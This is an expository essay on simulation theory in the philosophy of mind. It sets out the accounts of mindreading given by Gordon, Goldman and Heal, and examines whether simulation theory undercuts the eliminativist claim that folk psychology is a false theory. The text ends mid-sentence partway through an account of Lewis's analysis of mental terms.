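# Simulation theory and whether folk psychology can be refuted

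## Eliminativism, theory-theory and the simulation alternative

Simulation theory is a view in the philosophy of mind and cognitive science about mindreading, which means working out what other people think, want or will do. Simulation theorists believe that people do this mainly by using their own mental processes as a model of the other person's, imagining themselves in that person's place and seeing what they would then think or decide. Their main opponents, the theory-theorists, believe that mindreading draws on information stored in the mind about how minds work. The dispute interests philosophers partly because it might affect the case for eliminativism, the view that beliefs and desires do not exist. Eliminativists argue that beliefs and desires are things an everyday theory of mind assumes in order to explain behaviour, and that this theory is false. If people understand one another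 without a theory, there may be no such theory to refute.

### The eliminativist argument

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) gives an example of one of the simplest kinds of mindreading. Steve wants a banana, and he believes that there are none at home and that the grocery store has some. Anyone who knows this can explain why he has just gone out, predict where he is heading and arrange to meet him there.

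The term "propositional attitude" goes back to Bertrand Russell and refers to a mental state whose content can be put in a that-clause. When Steve believes that the store has bananas, the content is that the store has bananas, and believing is the attitude he takes to it. He might instead hope or doubt that the store has bananas, which would change the attitude but not the content. Desires also fit this pattern, though the wording is slightly awkward, as in "Steve desires that he have a banana."

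Folk psychology is the everyday practice of describing, explaining and predicting people by their beliefs, desires and other mental states. Stich and Ravenscroft (1994) point out in *What is folk psychology?* that almost everyone will say that a motorist approaching a red light will stop, and that predictions of this kind nearly always come true. People also make predictions without putting them into words. When a baseball umpire throws a star player out of the game, spectators look at the hot-tempered manager before he has moved. Many philosophers also use "folk psychology" for a theory that they suppose underlies this practice. The double use has caused a good deal of confusion, so it is safer to call the supposed theory a "folk theory" and keep "folk psychology" for the practice.

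Paul Churchland (1981) gave the best-known statement of eliminativism in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*. He argued that the common-sense conception of the mind is a theory, and one so defective that a completed neuroscience will displace it instead of absorbing it. Beliefs would then turn out not to exist, like witches or phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. Historians disagree about whether Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation because he wanted to abolish slavery or because he thought it would weaken the Confederacy, but both explanations are wrong if nobody has ever wanted or thought anything.

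Eliminativists do not always set out their reasoning step by step. Stich and Ravenscroft find four separate claims in it:

1. "Belief", "desire" and similar words are theoretical terms, and the theory they belong to is a common-sense theory of the mind.
2. That theory is seriously mistaken. Much of what it implies about the causes of behaviour is false.
3. A mature science of the mind and brain will explain behaviour without mentioning beliefs or desires.
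4. Beliefs, desires and the other states of common-sense psychology do not exist.

Claim 2 presupposes claim 1, because only something that contains claims can be mistaken, and a theory contains claims whereas a skill or habit need not. The links among the other claims are looser. Some writers seem to infer directly from the theory's falsity that beliefs don't exist, after which claim 3 needs little further argument. Others seem to infer claim 3 from claim 2, and then claim 4 from claim 3, though Stich and Ravenscroft report that explicit arguments for the last step are hard to find.

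Either route requires more than showing that a theory is false, because the things a theory first described often turn out to exist even when the theory is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* gives the example of light. When physicists replaced the old theory of light, they identified light with a form of electromagnetic radiation rather than concluding that it had never existed. Belief in demons was abandoned, however, because nothing in the modern account of mental disorder is similar enough to a malevolent spirit to be called a demon. An eliminativist has to show that beliefs are like demons in this respect and not like light.

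Churchland's own case was mostly for claim 2. He listed mental phenomena that the folk theory barely explains, including sleep, mental illness, memory and the way infants and animals learn without language. He complained that the theory has hardly improved since Sophocles and that people now apply it to fewer things, since they once explained the wind and the sea by their moods as well. He also doubted that it would fit with the emerging findings of neuroscience and evolutionary biology. He granted that explanatory failures on this scale do not yet show that the theory is false, only that its falsity is a real possibility. That seems right, and a defender might add that a theory meant to explain actions, such as why Steve went out, need not also explain sleep.

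Most of the debate about eliminativism has focused on claim 2, but a few critics challenged claim 1 before the simulation theorists did. Some said that the principles of common-sense psychology are partly norms about how people ought to think, or are true by definition, and so are not causal generalisations. Others said that talk of beliefs and desires exists mainly for warning, promising, congratulating and the like. Eliminativists tend to concede most of this but reply that people also use such talk to explain and predict, and that they need a theory to do so.

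Claim 1 may also be stronger than the eliminativist needs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on eliminativism, it is enough that people have concepts of mental states and that those concepts ascribe certain properties to the states. Still, the standard argument assumes that folk psychology is a theory, and it is fair to ask why anyone should think so.

### Tacit theory and theory-theory

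The idea that people apply a theory when they say why Steve went out, or even what they themselves want for lunch, came from philosophers. Ordinary people do not think that they are doing this. In 1956 Wilfrid Sellars imagined ancestors whose language has words only for public objects and their properties. One of them, a genius called Jones, notices that the others behave intelligently even when they are not talking. To explain this, he proposes that inner episodes, rather like silent speech, cause what they say and do. He teaches the theory to the others, who apply it first to their neighbours and then to themselves. With practice, they learn to report their own inner episodes without first watching their own behaviour.

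Sellars did not believe that this had happened. He argued that if it had, people would talk about their thoughts just as they do now, yet the talk would be theoretical and open to error. Stich and Ravenscroft add, importantly for eliminativists, that Jones's theory might have been badly wrong, in which case every report of a thought that anyone has made in its terms would be false, however sincere.

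Churchland also argued that folk psychology is structured like a physical theory. Physics uses expressions such as "has a mass of *n*", which describe a particular thing once a number replaces *n*. Its laws rely on relations between the numbers. For any *m* and *f*, a body with mass *m* under a net force *f* accelerates at *f*/*m*. "Believes that *p*" works in the same way, with a proposition in place of the number, and here the laws rely on logical relations. For any *p*, someone who fears that *p* desires that not-*p*. For any *p* and *q*, someone who believes that *p*, and believes that if *p* then *q*, will believe that *q*, barring confusion or distraction. The parallel shows that common-sense generalisations about the mind can be written as laws, but it doesn't show whether anybody has such laws in their head and uses them to predict what other people will do.

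Jones could state his theory and teach it. An obvious objection to saying that ordinary people also have a theory of mind is that parents do not teach one to their children, and your neighbour would have no idea what you meant if you asked her for the principles of hers.

Cognitive science answered with the notion of a tacit theory, which is information that guides a person's judgements although the person cannot state it or notice using it. The standard example is grammar. English speakers hear at once that "a big red ball" sounds right and "a red big ball" sounds odd, but hardly any of them could give the rule. Linguists explain this ability by supposing that speakers have an internal grammar and use it without being aware of it. Davies (1994), in *The Mental Simulation Debate*, stresses that speakers may even lack the concepts they would need to understand the grammar if someone wrote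 it out for them. Psychologists have given a similar explanation of everyday physics, the ability to judge how ordinary objects will roll, fall or tip over. By the early 1990s this was the dominant way of explaining almost any mental ability.

In 1968 Jerry Fodor illustrated the strategy with a comic picture of a little man who lives in your head and keeps a library. When you want to tie your shoes, he takes down the volume called *Tying One's Shoes*, reads the first instruction and pushes a button that makes your left hand take hold of a lace. A serious theory replaces the little man with a staff of more limited ones, and keeps dividing the work until the operations are so elementary that the nervous system simply performs them. Stich and Ravenscroft add that the library may hold both books of statements, such as the laws of some branch of physics, and books of instructions for getting a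 task done. Instructions can work well or badly, but it makes no obvious sense to call them false, as one can with statements.

Theory-theory extends the strategy from grammar and physics to mindreading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997) traces the name to Adam Morton, who coined it in 1980 as a reminder that "folk psychology is a theory" is itself a theory, and not obviously a true one. Theory-theorists suppose that normal adults tacitly know a set of laws connecting mental states with what people perceive, with one another and with action. The law that turns up most often in the literature is the law of the practical syllogism:

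> If a person wants an outcome *G* and believes that doing *A* will bring about *G*, then, other things being equal, the person will decide to do *A*.

If Steve wants a banana (*G*) and believes that going to the grocery store (*A*) will get him one, we can predict from the law that, other things being equal, he will decide to go. For other things to be equal, Churchland's version of the law requires that the person be able to do *A*, have no conflicting desires and prefer no other way of getting *G*. The prediction therefore no longer follows if Steve has a broken leg and cannot get to the store, or if he would rather get a banana from a neighbour.

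David Lewis drew attention to what he called the platitudes of common-sense psychology, generalisations that nearly everyone accepts when asked, such as that people who want a drink tend to get one. Theory-theorists do not suppose that the laws stored in the head are simply these platitudes. People can produce platitudes indefinitely, so the head cannot store each one separately. A full account of how people predict each other would also almost certainly need principles that nobody finds obvious. Stich and Ravenscroft therefore suggest that a theory-theorist should expect a smaller set of more abstract principles, many of them tacit, that imply the platitudes among other things.

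Nobody has managed to write down the laws of folk psychology. Alvin Goldman, one of the first simulation theorists, complained that the few laws on offer were vague or inaccurate, and asked why they should be so hard to state if people use them constantly. Stich and Nichols (1992), in *Folk Psychology*, replied that after three decades of work linguists still had no good grammar of a single natural language, and that this was no reason to think speakers do without one. The reply shows that people could have a tacit theory that no one can state. But the analogy with grammar is limited, because simulation is another candidate explanation for mindreading, while it is hard to see what besides a tacit grammar could explain the ability to speak a language.

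### The simulation alternative

Stich and Nichols explain simulation theory, before arguing against it, with a comparison they take from Arthur Ripstein. An aeronautical engineer who wants to know how a new plane will behave at a certain speed can calculate the answer from the plane's specifications and a textbook of aerodynamics, or she can build a model and watch it in a wind tunnel. Stich and Nichols note that she still needs some theory to use the wind tunnel, because she has to know which properties of the plane to copy. But once she has the model, she can watch how it behaves instead of working out the answer with equations.

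The engineer can use both methods in her head. She might learn aerodynamics so well that she calculates mentally and hardly notices. Theory-theorists think mindreading is like that, except that nobody had to study the theory from a textbook. Doing this with the wind tunnel is harder. If she merely imagines the model in the tunnel, no real air flows over a real wing, and unless she already knows a good deal about how planes behave, her imaginary plane can do anything.

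Predicting people is different because the predictor can use her own decision-making as the model. To predict what Steve will do, she imagines wanting a banana, having none at home and knowing of a store that sells them, and lets her decision-making run on these pretend inputs. It produces a decision to go to the store. Instead of acting on that decision, she predicts that Steve will go. She doesn't need the law of the practical syllogism to do this, just as a model plane can fly without the equations of aerodynamics. But she does need the right inputs, and Steve's decision-making must resemble hers.

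Robert Gordon, one of the first to propose simulation theory, still defends it. In *Rethinking the Simulation Theory*, Gordon (2025) argues that a brain that already has a system for planning its own actions would waste resources by acquiring, storing and applying a general theory of such systems, when it could use its own as a stand-in for the others. Brains are not always economical, but the argument does put some burden on theory-theorists to say what the extra theory is for.

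The idea that we understand others by imagining ourselves in their place is much older than the debate. Hume and Adam Smith included versions of it in their accounts of sympathy, and R. G. Collingwood made it a method for historians. In 1960 W. V. Quine described reporting someone's belief as a kind of dramatic performance, in which the speaker pretends to be in the other's state of mind and then says what comes naturally. The modern form dates from 1986, when Gordon published "Folk Psychology as Simulation" and Jane Heal published "Replication and Functionalism". They used different terms but opposed the same view. Goldman followed in 1989 with "Interpretation Psychologized". The three disagree about much, including how much a simulator must know about her own mind, but all deny that we understand others mainly by applying a theory.

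In *Replication and Functionalism*, first published in 1986, Heal (2003) proposes that we understand other people by replicating their thinking in our own. She was opposing the functionalist picture, on which we view people as we view stars, clouds or rock formations. On that picture, they are complicated objects whose insides we cannot see, so we watch what they do and form hypotheses about how the insides work.

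If Heal, Gordon and Goldman are right, the person who expects Steve at the grocery store uses no laws about belief and desire, even tacitly. Her prediction can still be wrong, since Steve may meet a friend on the way and forget about the banana. But the eliminativist makes a stronger claim, that people rely on a false theory and that beliefs and desires therefore do not exist. Simulation theory raises the question of whether a practice can be false if it has no theory behind it.

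## How Gordon, Goldman and Heal say simulation works

Simulation theorists agree that people can predict one another without using laws about belief and desire. They disagree about what people do instead, and some versions of the theory contain more that an eliminativist could attack than others. Following a single prediction through all three accounts helps show how they differ.

Suppose you are playing chess with your friend Ruth, who wants to win. Her queen can take one of your rooks. Your bishop defends the rook from the far corner of the board, so she would lose her queen by taking it, but she has not noticed the bishop. You predict that she will take the rook.

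### Goldman: pretended inputs and introspection

Goldman's account is the closest of the three to the wind-tunnel comparison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides it into three stages:

1. *Simulation.* You pretend to want what Ruth wants and to believe what she believes, including that nothing defends the rook. You feed these pretended states into your own decision-making, which runs off-line. It produces a pretend decision to take the rook, and your hand stays where it is.
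2. *Introspection.* You detect the pretend decision and classify it as a decision, rather than as a hope or a guess.
3. *Attribution.* You judge that Ruth will decide to take the rook.

Goldman thinks that to read someone's mind is to judge that she is in a certain mental state. He therefore counts only the last stage as mindreading, and the earlier stages as causes of that judgement.

People can also use the method to explain what someone has already done. As Shannon Spaulding describes it in *Simulation Theory*, you imagine yourself in the other person's situation and look for mental states that could have made you act as she did. If Ruth's move had surprised you, you might have tried out beliefs and desires until it occurred to you that she had not noticed the bishop.

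In 1989 Goldman set out how a simulation can be accurate although the simulator has no theory of the thing she is simulating. Davies quotes the passage, which gives two conditions:

- The simulator starts in the same states as the other person, or in relevantly similar ones.
- The process that drives the simulation is the same as the process that drives the other person, or relevantly similar to it.

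If both conditions hold, the simulator will end up in a state that matches the other person's. Goldman calls this kind of simulation process-driven. A theory-driven simulation is more like the imaginary plane in the imaginary wind tunnel, which flies the way the engineer already believes planes fly.

Either condition can fail in the chess game. If you cannot ignore your own bishop, you start from a belief Ruth does not have and wrongly predict that she will leave the rook alone. If she is a much stronger player who chooses her moves in a way you can't follow, you may start from the right beliefs and still predict the wrong move.

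Both conditions apply only to the first stage. They ensure that your pretend decision matches Ruth's real one, but not that you will recognise it as a decision. Critics have concentrated on this second stage. In *Simulation and Self-knowledge* (1996), the theory-theorist Peter Carruthers asked what you recognise the state *as* when you classify it, and he thinks Goldman has no good answer. If you recognise it as the kind of state that normally leads to action, you are using a theory about what mental states do. If you recognise it by how it feels, every kind of mental state must have its own feeling, which Carruthers doubts. Someone can think "If the party is a bore I shall go to sleep" as an intention or as a prediction. Carruthers finds no difference in feeling between the two, yet he knows immediately which he has in mind.

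In his 2006 book *Simulating Minds*, Goldman describes introspection as a process that takes the neural properties of a mental state as input and classifies the state. This seems to deal with the party example, because the process could respond to neural differences that nobody can feel. But it is still unclear what you are thinking when you think of a state as a decision. A theory-theorist can reply that you are thinking of it as a state with certain typical causes and effects.

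Psychologists can also test Goldman's account. If people understand other minds by way of their own, children should report their own beliefs correctly before they can report other people's. Carruthers cites research from the early 1990s in which children made the same sorts of mistake about themselves and about others, and stopped making them at about the same age. This counts against Goldman's account, though probably not decisively, because many of the mistakes concerned false beliefs. A child who did not yet understand that beliefs can be false might make these mistakes about both herself and others, however well she could introspect.

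### Gordon: becoming the other person

Gordon thinks you simulate Ruth by imagining being her, much as an actor becomes a character. While you do this, the word "I" refers to her, so "my queen" is her queen and the rook that "I" can take is yours. He rejects the view that you use introspection to find out what you would do in Ruth's seat and then infer that she will do the same.

Davies quotes an example from Gordon's 1986 paper that shows how Gordon thinks the decision is made. You imagine hearing footsteps in the basement and ask yourself, "What shall I do now?" You answer by deciding, though only in pretence. You base the decision on the imagined footsteps and on real facts, such as that you would be unlikely to hear footsteps unless there were an intruder and that an intruder would be very bad. Gordon says you can predict what other people will do in the same way, adjusting for how they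 differ from you. To predict Ruth's move, you imagine being her, look at the board, see an undefended rook, and decide to take it.

To explain how you can also say what Ruth believes, Gordon uses an idea from the philosopher Gareth Evans, who noticed that people usually find out what they believe by thinking about the world rather than looking inward. If someone asks whether you believe that Manchester is bigger than Sheffield, you think about the two cities and report your conclusion as your belief. If you have no idea which is bigger, you have no belief on the matter. Gordon calls this an ascent routine, because it goes up from a question about the world ("Is it the case that *p*?") to an answer about a mind ("I believe that *p*").

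He thinks people use the same routine inside a simulation. To find out whether Ruth believes the rook is safe to take, you ask, as Ruth, whether it is safe to take. From where she sits it is, so you conclude "I believe it is safe to take", where "I" refers to Ruth. You do this without examining any of your own mental states.

Carruthers found a gap in this account and suggested how Gordon might fill it. When you say "I believe that the rook is safe to take" while pretending to be Ruth, you have not asserted anything about Ruth, because the sentence is part of the pretence. You still have to get to the sincere assertion "Ruth believes that the rook is safe to take." Carruthers proposes that people are disposed to replace "I" with the other person's name when a simulation ends. He thinks this replacement involves a tacit assumption that the two people are relevantly similar, and so a kind of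 inference from me to you. But it requires neither introspection nor a prior concept of belief, which Carruthers thinks are the things Gordon most needs to avoid.

Goldman, Heal and others object that simulating a state is different from attributing it. They argue that to attribute a belief to Ruth, you have to judge that she has it, which requires the concept of belief. Gordon replies that most everyday mindreading involves no such judgement. On his view, you can get ready to capture Ruth's queen with your bishop without ever thinking that she believes something. He may be right that people often do without such judgements, but they also say things like "She thinks it's undefended," and he needs the ascent routine to explain how they can.

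Gordon has since argued that simulation usually starts from the world and not from the simulator's own mind. When your brain plans a walk, it has to take account of a puddle in the path, but it doesn't need to label the puddle as a fact according to you. He proposes that when the brain reuses its planning system to interpret other people, it leaves the same facts in place unless there is a reason to change them. Leaving a fact in place is enough to treat the other person as knowing it. In his example, someone strolls into a deep puddle while looking at a phone. To make sense of this, you disconnect the puddle from their planning, which amounts to treating them as ignorant of it. To attribute a false belief, you also have to put something in the puddle's place, such as a dry path. In Ruth's case, you replace the rook defended by the bishop with an undefended one.

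If this is right, it should be easier to attribute knowledge than belief. Gordon cites a 2021 review in which Jonathan Phillips and colleagues report that non-human primates and young children can attribute knowledge but not belief, and that no group shows the opposite pattern. The finding fits his account well, but theory-theorists may be able to accept it too. Gordon quotes the neuroscientist Rebecca Saxe, a leading supporter of the theory-based approach, as agreeing that people explain most actions by facts and mention beliefs only as a correction. He replies that simulation explains why the facts carry over from one person to another, whereas a theory-theorist has to assume this separately.

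### Does the ascent routine work for desire and fear?

The best-known objection to the ascent routine is that it seems to work only for belief. In a 2011 book, Carruthers said he could not see how to extend it to goals, decisions and intentions, let alone to wondering, supposing or fearing. In the chess game, asking whether Ruth will notice your bishop tells you only what you expect, not whether you fear it. Similarly, asking whether you will win does not tell you whether you want to. Asking whether winning would be good does not settle that either, because people often want things they think are bad for them.

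In *Ascent Routines for Propositional Attitudes*, Gordon (2007) answered that the objection depends on an unnecessary assumption that had influenced earlier discussions of the routine. Without it, he argued, a procedure can find a suitable lower-level utterance for any propositional attitude. The speaker reuses whatever process would have produced that utterance, but reports the attitude instead. Carruthers's own description of Gordon's theory suggests how this could work for desire. Small children express their wishes before they can describe them, and adults could teach them to put "I want" in front of what they were already going to say. Similarly, "Is it raining?" could become "I wonder whether it is raining."

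The revised routine is clearly better than one that handles only belief. It works best for attitudes that people have a standard way of voicing, and it is harder to see how it would apply to a fear that somebody has never expressed and would rather not think about. Goldman also worried that a speaker must already recognise her state as a desire to choose "I want" over "I believe". Gordon could reply that a child who has learned to say "I want a biscuit" where she used to say "Biscuit!" does not need to choose, because she says it out of habit. This seems plausible for small children, though perhaps less so for an adult wondering whether she hopes for something or merely expects it.

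In 1996 Carruthers raised another objection, which may be harder to answer. People often know what they have just been thinking even when they neither said it nor acted on it. For example, you may know that you considered moving a pawn before you settled on the rook. Carruthers argued that Gordon could explain this knowledge only if you inferred it from your own behaviour, but a pawn move you considered and dropped leaves no behaviour to infer it from. The objection is about self-knowledge, so it doesn't directly threaten Gordon's explanation of how you predicted Ruth's move. But if people need a theory to know their own passing thoughts, they have a theory of mind after all.

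### Heal: thinking about the same subject matter

Heal would say that you predict Ruth's move by thinking about the chess position as she sees it, and would not mention any mechanism in your head. If a queen can take an undefended rook, taking it is the obvious move, and you see this with the same skill you use on your own turn. Someone who knew a great deal of psychology but had never learned chess would have little idea what Ruth was going to do. Heal also gives the example of arithmetic, where you predict someone's answer to a sum by doing the sum yourself.

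She calls this co-cognition. Heal (2009), in *Co-Cognition and Off-Line Simulation*, distinguishes two ways of understanding the simulation approach. The first treats it as an empirical hypothesis about "sub-personal" workings, meaning the parts and processes inside a person that make her abilities possible. Heal recommends the second, which treats it as an a priori claim about how certain abilities of whole persons are related. We can establish an a priori claim by reflection, without experiments.

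Heal (1994) argues in *Simulation vs. Theory Theory* that the ability to think about someone's thoughts is an extension of the ability to think about what those thoughts are about. When I think about your thought that *p*, I use the same skills that I use when I judge that *p* myself or wonder whether it is so. She disagrees with theory-theorists, who start from the fact that thoughts are very different from the things they are about. Knowing about bank rates does not help anyone look after babies, and theory-theorists reason that it should not help anyone understand another person's thoughts about bank rates either. On their view, understanding those thoughts requires separate knowledge about thoughts.

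Heal supports this by comparing it to thinking about possibilities. People can judge that it is raining, and they can also ask themselves "What if it rains?" If judging that *p* would lead someone to judge that *q*, then wondering "What if *p*?" will probably lead them to conclude that if *p*, then *q*. Otherwise we would have no reason to say that they were wondering about *p*. Heal grants that if neuroscientists found different areas of the brain active in the two cases, this might cause trouble for the idea that the brain runs its ordinary reasoning off-line. But nobody would conclude that people have two separate theories, one of what is actual and one of what is possible. In her view, thinking about other people's thoughts is related to thinking about the world in much the same way.

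The comparison is persuasive about the content of thoughts. It is very hard to imagine someone who could tell what Ruth will conclude from the rook's being undefended but had no idea what follows from that fact. The comparison doesn't rule out every kind of theory, though, since a person might use her own grasp of chess as one step in a prediction that a theory otherwise guides. Heal says she has not demonstrated her claim, only proposed the sort of consideration that could support it, and she allows that studies of child development might help to confirm or elaborate it. Goldman thinks the whole question is empirical. He compares the philosopher's part in answering it to that of a theoretical physicist, who proposes theories that experimenters then test.

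Heal's claim also covers only transitions between states that have content, and only when the content makes the transition intelligible as reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates this with someone who wants sushi and believes that she can order some by calling a restaurant named Yama Sushi. You can predict that she will call the restaurant by thinking about how to get sushi. But to predict how a certain drug will affect her mind, you need information about what the drug does to people, which you can't get by thinking about the content of her beliefs. You could take the drug yourself and see, but the encyclopedia notes that this would not count as mental simulation.

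A single prediction may require both methods. If Ruth has taken a strong sleeping pill, you can still use co-cognition to work out which move she would make if she were thinking clearly. But to judge how likely she is to be thinking clearly, you need to know what sleeping pills do.

### Resemblance and reuse

Simulation theorists have also tried to say exactly what makes one mental state a simulation of another. Their first idea was resemblance:

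> *Resemblance.* One mental state simulates another if it resembles the other in significant respects, such as its content, what it tends to cause, how it feels or its basis in the brain.

Suppose Lisa is looking at a yellow banana and you are picturing one. Your image resembles her visual experience, so the definition counts it as a simulation of her experience, which seems right. But her experience also resembles your image, so the definition implies that Lisa, who is just looking at a banana, is simulating what you imagine. Goldman therefore added that the simulating state must also fulfil one of its functions by resembling the other. Plausibly, mental images have the function of resembling visual experiences, but not vice versa.

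The philosopher Susan Hurley thought that even the improved definition would count some theorising as simulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia explains why with a character called Rosanna the Super-Reasoner, who knows so much about vision that she can produce an image of a banana by reasoning from this knowledge. Her image resembles Lisa's experience and is supposed to, yet she has produced it in just the way that a theory-theorist would expect. Hurley concluded that the important thing is how the state comes about:

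In simulation as *reuse*, mental state A simulates mental state B if B comes from a mechanism doing its primary job and A comes from a mechanism of the same type doing a different job.

You reuse your visual system when you picture a banana, and Rosanna does not, so only your image is a simulation. Goldman replied with a case of reuse without resemblance. If you picture the Golden Gate Bridge while Lisa looks at her banana, you reuse the kind of mechanism she is using, but it would be bizarre to say you are simulating her experience.

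One solution is to require both resemblance and reuse, as the encyclopedia does, but Heal objects to this too. Suppose people have two decision-making mechanisms that follow the same principles, one for real beliefs and desires and one for imagined ones. Then your pretend decision to take the rook comes from a different kind of mechanism than Ruth's decision does, and the combined definition implies you have not simulated her. Heal thinks the definition therefore depends too much on how the brain happens to be built. Gregory Currie and Ian Ravenscroft, also simulation theorists, reply that one mechanism is more economical than two. They add that people use their real beliefs when they reason about imagined situations, which would be hard to explain if there were two mechanisms.

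The evidence for reuse is fairly good for mental images. For example, some patients with brain damage who fail to notice the left half of what is in front of them also leave out the left half of scenes they imagine. According to the encyclopedia, there is little direct evidence that imagined beliefs come from the mechanism that produces real ones, and the main argument is that evolution would probably not have produced a second mechanism when the first could be reused. This is a weakness for Goldman, since the dispute with eliminativists is about beliefs. Heal's account does not depend on such evidence.

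Spaulding uses a baseball example from William Ramsey to argue that even shared processes are not enough for simulation. A spectator sees that a runner has strayed too far from first base and that the pitcher has noticed. She works out that the pitcher thinks he can easily throw the runner out and wants to do it, so she predicts a throw to first base. She has gone through much the same process of seeing and reasoning as the pitcher. But according to Spaulding, she has only used her sight and reasoning in the normal way, to find out facts, and has made the prediction by theorising.

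The example shows how far apart the three accounts are. Goldman has to show that the spectator's decision-making was also running off-line to copy the pitcher's. Gordon and Heal would probably not accept Spaulding's description. They think theory-theorists have often mistaken finding out the facts, and seeing what those facts give someone reason to do, for the use of a theory of mind.

### How much theory each account leaves in place

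Davies points out that theory-theorists make several claims that can be accepted or rejected separately. They make claims about how adults predict and explain one another and about how children learn to do it. Many also have views about what mental states are and what it takes to have the concept of a mental state. Someone could consistently think that people make predictions by simulating, but that having the concept of belief is a matter of tacitly knowing a theory. This matters for eliminativism because the eliminativist's first claim is that "belief" and "desire" are theoretical terms, and an account of how you predicted Ruth's move may not affect whether that claim is true.

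Of the three, Gordon gives theory the smallest role. He thinks even generalisations such as "People tend to avoid puddles" usually come from simulation. In *Simulation, Predictive Coding, and the Shared World* (2021), he remarks that he accepts this one without having watched many people approach puddles, and that he has probably just projected his own wish to stay dry. When he asks himself whether a runner in a hundred-metre race would go round a puddle, he finds no rule to apply. He imagines wanting both to win and to stay dry, and the answer depends on whether it is a real race or a practice run. He hopes simulation will explain not only how people make predictions but also what they mean when they talk about beliefs. If he is right, eliminativists will find very little theory in folk psychology to call false. But he has to make the ascent routine work for every attitude and explain how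 people know their own unspoken thoughts.

Goldman has a weaker defence against the eliminativist, although his account of prediction is the most detailed. When his two conditions hold, the simulation itself needs no theory. But by 2006 he accepted that mindreading also uses some stored theory, and he never expected simulation to explain how people come to have mental concepts. He suggested in 1989 that people's understanding of these concepts comes mainly from their own case, together with the relations of mental states to perception and action. Carruthers replied that if those relations are part of the concept of belief, Goldman has become a theory-theorist about concepts. So Goldman can claim that the concept of belief is safe from refutation only if people can classify their own mental states without a theory.

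Heal concedes more than Gordon or Goldman. She allows that people who think about others' thoughts may need general notions such as belief, desire and action, and that they know some truisms connecting them, such as that beliefs and desires tend to lead to action. But she denies that they have a theory from which they could deduce what someone with the particular beliefs *p*, *q* and *r* and the particular desire *s* will do. She suspects that no theory humans could know would give such specific predictions, partly because of the frame problem, the difficulty of stating in rules which of countless known facts bear on a decision.

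Carruthers accepts much of this. To predict how someone will react when a brick she believes is a cube looks oblong from another side, he says, you need either a theory of the concept *cubic* or your own grasp of it. He finds the second much more plausible, since people would otherwise need a separate theory for every concept, including *cow* and *car*. He calls this simulation within a theory, and he takes Heal to hold a similar view. Heal might object to the label, but the truisms she accepts are not very different from the laws Churchland had in mind. If they are false, using co-cognition to fill in the details won't save folk psychology.

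Churchland complains that folk psychology cannot explain sleep or mental illness. Heal restricts co-cognition to rational transitions, so its failure to explain these phenomena does not count against it to the extent that they are not matters of reasoning. But then, by her own account, whatever people ordinarily believe about them is a theory, and it could easily be false.

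## The argument that simulation leaves nothing to refute

Simulation theorists can put their reply to the eliminativist in three premises:

1. People describe, explain and predict one another by simulation.
2. Simulating somebody does not involve using a theory of mind.
3. Only a theory can be radically false.

It seems to follow that folk psychology cannot be radically false. A radically false theory, such as the theory of phlogiston, is wrong about what exists, not only about details. If folk psychology cannot be wrong in this way, eliminativists lose their usual reason for saying that there are no beliefs.

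Stich and Nichols trace the argument to page 170 of Gordon's 1986 paper and page 182 of Goldman's 1989 paper. Goldman states it cautiously in *Interpretation Psychologized* (1989), saying that if there is no folk theory, "an important premise for eliminativism is no longer available", and he credits the point to Gordon. This removes one argument against the existence of beliefs but gives no argument for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on mental simulation goes further, saying that without an underlying theory the debate between eliminativists and their realist opponents would be baseless. That would also be a problem for realists like Fodor, who expect science to show that folk psychology is a good theory, because science can't confirm a theory that doesn't exist.

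Stich and Nichols thought simulation theory very implausible, but in 1992 they agreed that it would defeat eliminativism if it were true. They enjoyed the irony that eliminativists say beliefs don't exist because the theory that posits them is false, while Gordon and Goldman say the tacit folk theory itself doesn't exist. For a while, people on both sides accepted that simulation theory would defeat eliminativism, but by 1994 Stich had changed his mind.

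Critics have also challenged the first two premises, partly with experiments. But the argument has a problem even if both are true, because people use the concept of belief for more than making predictions.

### What people say about the mind

Stich and Ravenscroft argue that when philosophers use "folk psychology" to name a theory, they can mean either of two things. On the *internal* reading, it is whatever information in people's heads enables them to predict and explain behaviour. On the *external* reading, it is the set of platitudes that people accept when asked, or a theory that organises those platitudes, whether or not anyone uses it to predict anything. One of their example platitudes is that if someone who believes all scorpions are poisonous comes to believe that Henry's pet is a scorpion, she will typically come to believe that Henry's pet is poisonous.

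Simulation theory implies that folk psychology, on the internal reading, does not exist. But simulation theorists do not deny that people accept the platitude about the scorpion and many others like it. A philosopher could collect these platitudes and look for a smaller set of principles that imply them. The result would be a theory, and it might be badly mistaken. Stich and Ravenscroft conclude that simulation theory would not refute eliminativism but would only force eliminativists to adopt the external reading.

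Stich credits Ravenscroft with proposing this argument first. Gerard O'Brien made much the same argument at about the same time, and Stich says that Ian Hunt and Kenneth Taylor also helped to persuade him. In *A Conflation of Folk Psychologies* (1993), O'Brien criticised a different paper by Stich for failing to distinguish the theory of mind implicit in folk psychology from the mechanism that produces people's everyday judgements about minds.

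Physics provides a useful comparison. Barker (2002), in *Computer Modeling and the Fate of Folk Psychology*, notes that most people still tend to think that motion requires force, centuries after Newton showed that only a change of motion does. Suppose a cricketer catches balls by a trained skill that involves no physics. If asked why the ball keeps moving, she might say that the throw put a force into it which gradually runs out. That answer is false, even though the skill itself isn't the kind of thing that can be true or false.

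Stich and Ravenscroft admit that the external reading gives eliminativists a less satisfying target. The principles that organise the platitudes may have nothing to do with how people predict one another, so learning that they are false may not be very interesting. There may also be more than one way to organise the same platitudes. Linguists have a similar problem if they want a grammar only to fit speakers' judgements about sentences, because several quite different grammars might fit equally well. If the deeper concepts of the folk theory depend on which philosopher organised the platitudes, eliminativists don't have a definite theory to attack.

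The second problem seems less serious than the first. Any adequate theory that organises the platitudes has to imply them, so if enough of the platitudes are false, every such theory is false. The platitudes also already mention belief and desire. An eliminativist about belief can therefore attack the platitudes, which the competing theories share, and ignore how the theories differ.

As for the first problem, David Lewis's account of meaning explains why the platitudes might matter even if nobody predicts with them. Lewis treated them as a theory that gives words like "belief", "desire" and "pain" their meaning. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, we first write all the platitudes as one long sentence, *T*(*t*₁, …, *t*ₙ), where the *t*'s are the mental words and the rest of the vocabulary is non-mental. We then replace each mental word with a variable and say that exactly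 one set of things fits:

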